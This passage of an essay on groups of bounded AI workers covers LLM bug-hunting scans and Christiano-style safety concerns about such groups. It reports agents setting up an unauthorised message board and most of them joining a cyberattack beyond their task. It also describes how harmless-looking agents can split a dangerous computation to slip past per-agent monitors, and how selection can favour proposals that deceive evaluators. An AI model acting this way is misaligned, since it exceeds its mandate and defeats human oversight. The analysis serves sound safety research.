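For *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on such methods, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and kept 30, only one of which was a real bug. It missed the known flaw because Gemma's analysis included a safety check that the code doesn't have.

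When clearbluejar ran the same model on the flawed file 17 more times, the model found the flaw every time. The original miss was bad luck, and a second sweep would probably have caught the flaw. The false alarms were a more lasting problem. Adding a selection step, with no change to the workers, cut the 30 findings to 5. In this step, the model judged whether an attacker could actually reach each reported bug, and the real flaw passed in all five tests. The whole project cost about $12.

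A second sweep helps only with flaws that a worker sometimes notices. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, giving each model the relevant files. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. Its success rate on a single pass would predict nearly 90 if every flaw were equally easy to notice and the passes were independent. It found fewer because models notice some flaws almost every time and others hardly ever.

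Using different models helped because they miss different flaws. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, while four passes by the best model cost $128. But even 40 passes by ten models, with a briefing on each file, missed 11 flaws, nine of them in C programs. For a flaw that no available worker can notice, d is zero and extra workers add only false alarms.

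These numbers probably overstate the models' ability somewhat, because an AI system had already found every flaw in the set. For each flaw they found, the models also produced three or four distinct findings for somebody to review. A real sweep would require far more review per flaw, because nearly all files contain no serious flaw.

Other results vary widely. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three small models each checked 224 files one by one, and a large share of their alarms were false. But a round-up by the training company PentesterLab (2026) describes a case where dividing the search worked better than leaving it to one capable agent. Eddie Zhang, a security researcher, tested several systems on a flaw in phpIPAM, a network management program, before anyone had published a description of it. An agent that chose where to look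 missed the flaw after almost 12 hours of work. A local model that went through the code file by file found it every time, using about twice as many tokens.

*Antaeus* (2026) reports that free-roaming agents tend to stop too early, and introduces a method for examining a whole codebase systematically. With Claude Opus 4.7, the method found 20 of 35 flaws, while the best competing approach found 13. Its results were also more consistent between runs, though it raised more false alarms than the free-roaming agents. Confining each worker to a small part of the codebase may therefore improve the group's search, because every part then has a worker examining it.

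### When the group selects something nobody wanted

The workers in these scans reported flaws because people had asked for them. Christiano was concerned about groups in which nobody intends any harm. Workers read one another's messages and pass parts of them on, and some ideas spread further than others. He worried that this could favour patterns of behaviour that spread well, and that such patterns might eventually pursue goals of their own. He thought security and reliability amplification could probably solve this, since both also apply to groups, but he still found the subject complicated and confusing.

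*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) compares a recent hacking incident to the spread of a disease. One AI agent set up an unauthorised message board, on which around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined a cyberattack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. These agents had far more freedom than the workers in Christiano's tree, so the incident is only weak evidence about bounded workers. It does show that harmful behaviour can spread through messages to agents that might not have started it themselves.

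A group can also start optimising by accident. In Christiano's example, one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another receives that description and answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question is reasonable, but together they make the group look for whatever scores highest on a description that is bound to be incomplete, and the user may hate the top-scoring action. Christiano didn't think sensible workers would be enough to prevent this. They would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them.

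Brute-force search makes this problem worse. Critics had asked how short-lived workers could have a creative insight that a person may reach only after years of thought. Christiano answered that a group could imitate insight by generating a huge number of proposals and evaluating each one. But he added that such a powerful search might turn up an attack on the evaluators, a proposal that wins by misleading or corrupting them.

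Suppose one proposal in 100,000 contains an argument that makes the evaluators give it the highest possible score. If the group considers 100 proposals, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one contains such an argument. If it considers a million, it should expect about ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 per cent. The group then picks the proposal with the highest score, which is almost certainly one of those ten, even though none of the workers was trying to deceive anyone. Without the selection step, a misleading proposal would have affected only one call in 100,000.

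The bug scans show a mild version of this, since the findings weren't attacks on the filter. Gemma's filter kept 30 findings, and 29 of them were wrong. Those 29 survived because the filter tested how convincing a report looked rather than whether the bug was real.

Christiano hoped that the group could put much more work into judging a proposal than into writing it. For example, a thousand workers might examine an idea that one worker produced in a minute. He considered it an open question whether they could do this securely while each saw only a small piece of the proposal.

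### Simple workers with a shared memory

Bounded workers lose their memory when their run ends, but they can leave notes for later workers. On the APNIC Blog, the security engineer Niels Provos describes a system that looks for vulnerabilities this way. Every agent starts with an empty memory and reads files on disk to catch up. A coordinating agent, which never reads the program under examination, decides which specialist to call next by relying on a shared journal of what earlier agents tried and found.

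An investigation costs $30 to $150 in model fees. Using GLM 5.1, a model with public weights, the system found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years and wrote a program that demonstrated it. Provos also reproduced the OpenBSD crash. This is less impressive as a search, because he steered part of the work by hand and knew the flaw well, having added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998.

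Shared notes remove any fixed limit on what a group can compute. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a tape of symbols, a current state and a finite table of rules. At each step, it reads the symbol in front of it and follows the rule for that symbol and its current state, which tells it what to write, which state to enter and which way to move one place along the tape. A worker can do one step in a few seconds without knowing what the machine is computing. If each worker leaves the tape and the state for the next, the group can run any program, given enough workers and tape.

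One Turing machine that can run any program has only 22 rules, while the workers Christiano felt fairly safe with could respond to a hundred million different inputs. Workers in meta-execution can also store the machine's tape in messages and use pointers to find their place on it. Checking that each worker gives harmless answers to all its possible inputs therefore doesn't show what the group can do, though a particular group wouldn't necessarily run whatever program an attacker sent it.

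Franco and Gershenson prove several results of this kind. In their simplest example, one agent sends a number and another runs a dangerous program if it receives that number. Each is harmless when tested alone. In another construction, one agent scrambles an input with a harmless calculation and passes the result to a second agent, whose program undoes the scrambling and completes the dangerous program's calculation. Running the two programs in sequence does the same thing as the dangerous program, though neither does so alone. A monitor that sees only one agent's work would let it through, even if it could recognise every dangerous program perfectly.

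They also describe groups in which each agent remembers only four short messages and follows a table small enough to check completely, but deciding whether the whole group will ever do something dangerous can still be PSPACE-hard. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an unreasonable amount of time. No known method solves all of these problems quickly.

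As with 3-SAT, this is a worst-case result, and a tree that answers questions about tram maintenance may be easy to check. The result also doesn't account for the number of calls required. A group that imitates a computer one step at a time needs at least one call per step, so it can't feasibly finish a search that would take a computer longer than the age of the universe.

### Limits on the whole group

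A limit on each worker prevents any worker from carrying out a long calculation alone. A longer calculation has to pass through messages or shared files, where somebody could in principle read it. But the limit doesn't guarantee that the messages will look suspicious or that anyone will have time to read them, and the group may still find something that no member could find alone. To limit the group's search, a designer would also have to restrict the number of calls, the selection step and access to a test.

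Limiting the total number of calls gives the firmest guarantee when the workers can only guess. A billion calls that each try one candidate cover about 2^30 candidates, far short of the 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key. The limit has to apply to the combined total of all the groups a person can start, since ten groups with a billion calls each can try ten times as many candidates.

A limit on calls is less effective against a group that knows where to look. In the search through 10,000 files, 100 calls on randomly chosen files would find the flaw 0.6 per cent of the time. If a rating step puts the flawed file among the top 100 half the time, calls on those 100 files raise the chance to 30 per cent. Clues also let a group succeed with fewer calls, as with the safe that clicks at each correct digit.

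A designer could restrict the selection step by limiting how hard the group selects and who receives the results. Comparing 100 proposals instead of a million makes an attack on the evaluators much less likely, though it also makes a brilliant proposal less likely. In a bug search, the designer could send the findings only to the people who maintain the software. The workers would do the same work, but an attacker could use the findings only by obtaining them before the maintainers had fixed the flaws.

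Removing the test makes a search more expensive but may not stop it. In the table above, the expected cost of finding the flaw rises from $175 with an automatic test to $4,300 with an expert, which a determined attacker could still afford. The attacker could also take the list and test the alarms on another machine, so the designer would have to control the list as well. A group that repairs software can't give up testing altogether, because it needs to check whether its repairs work.
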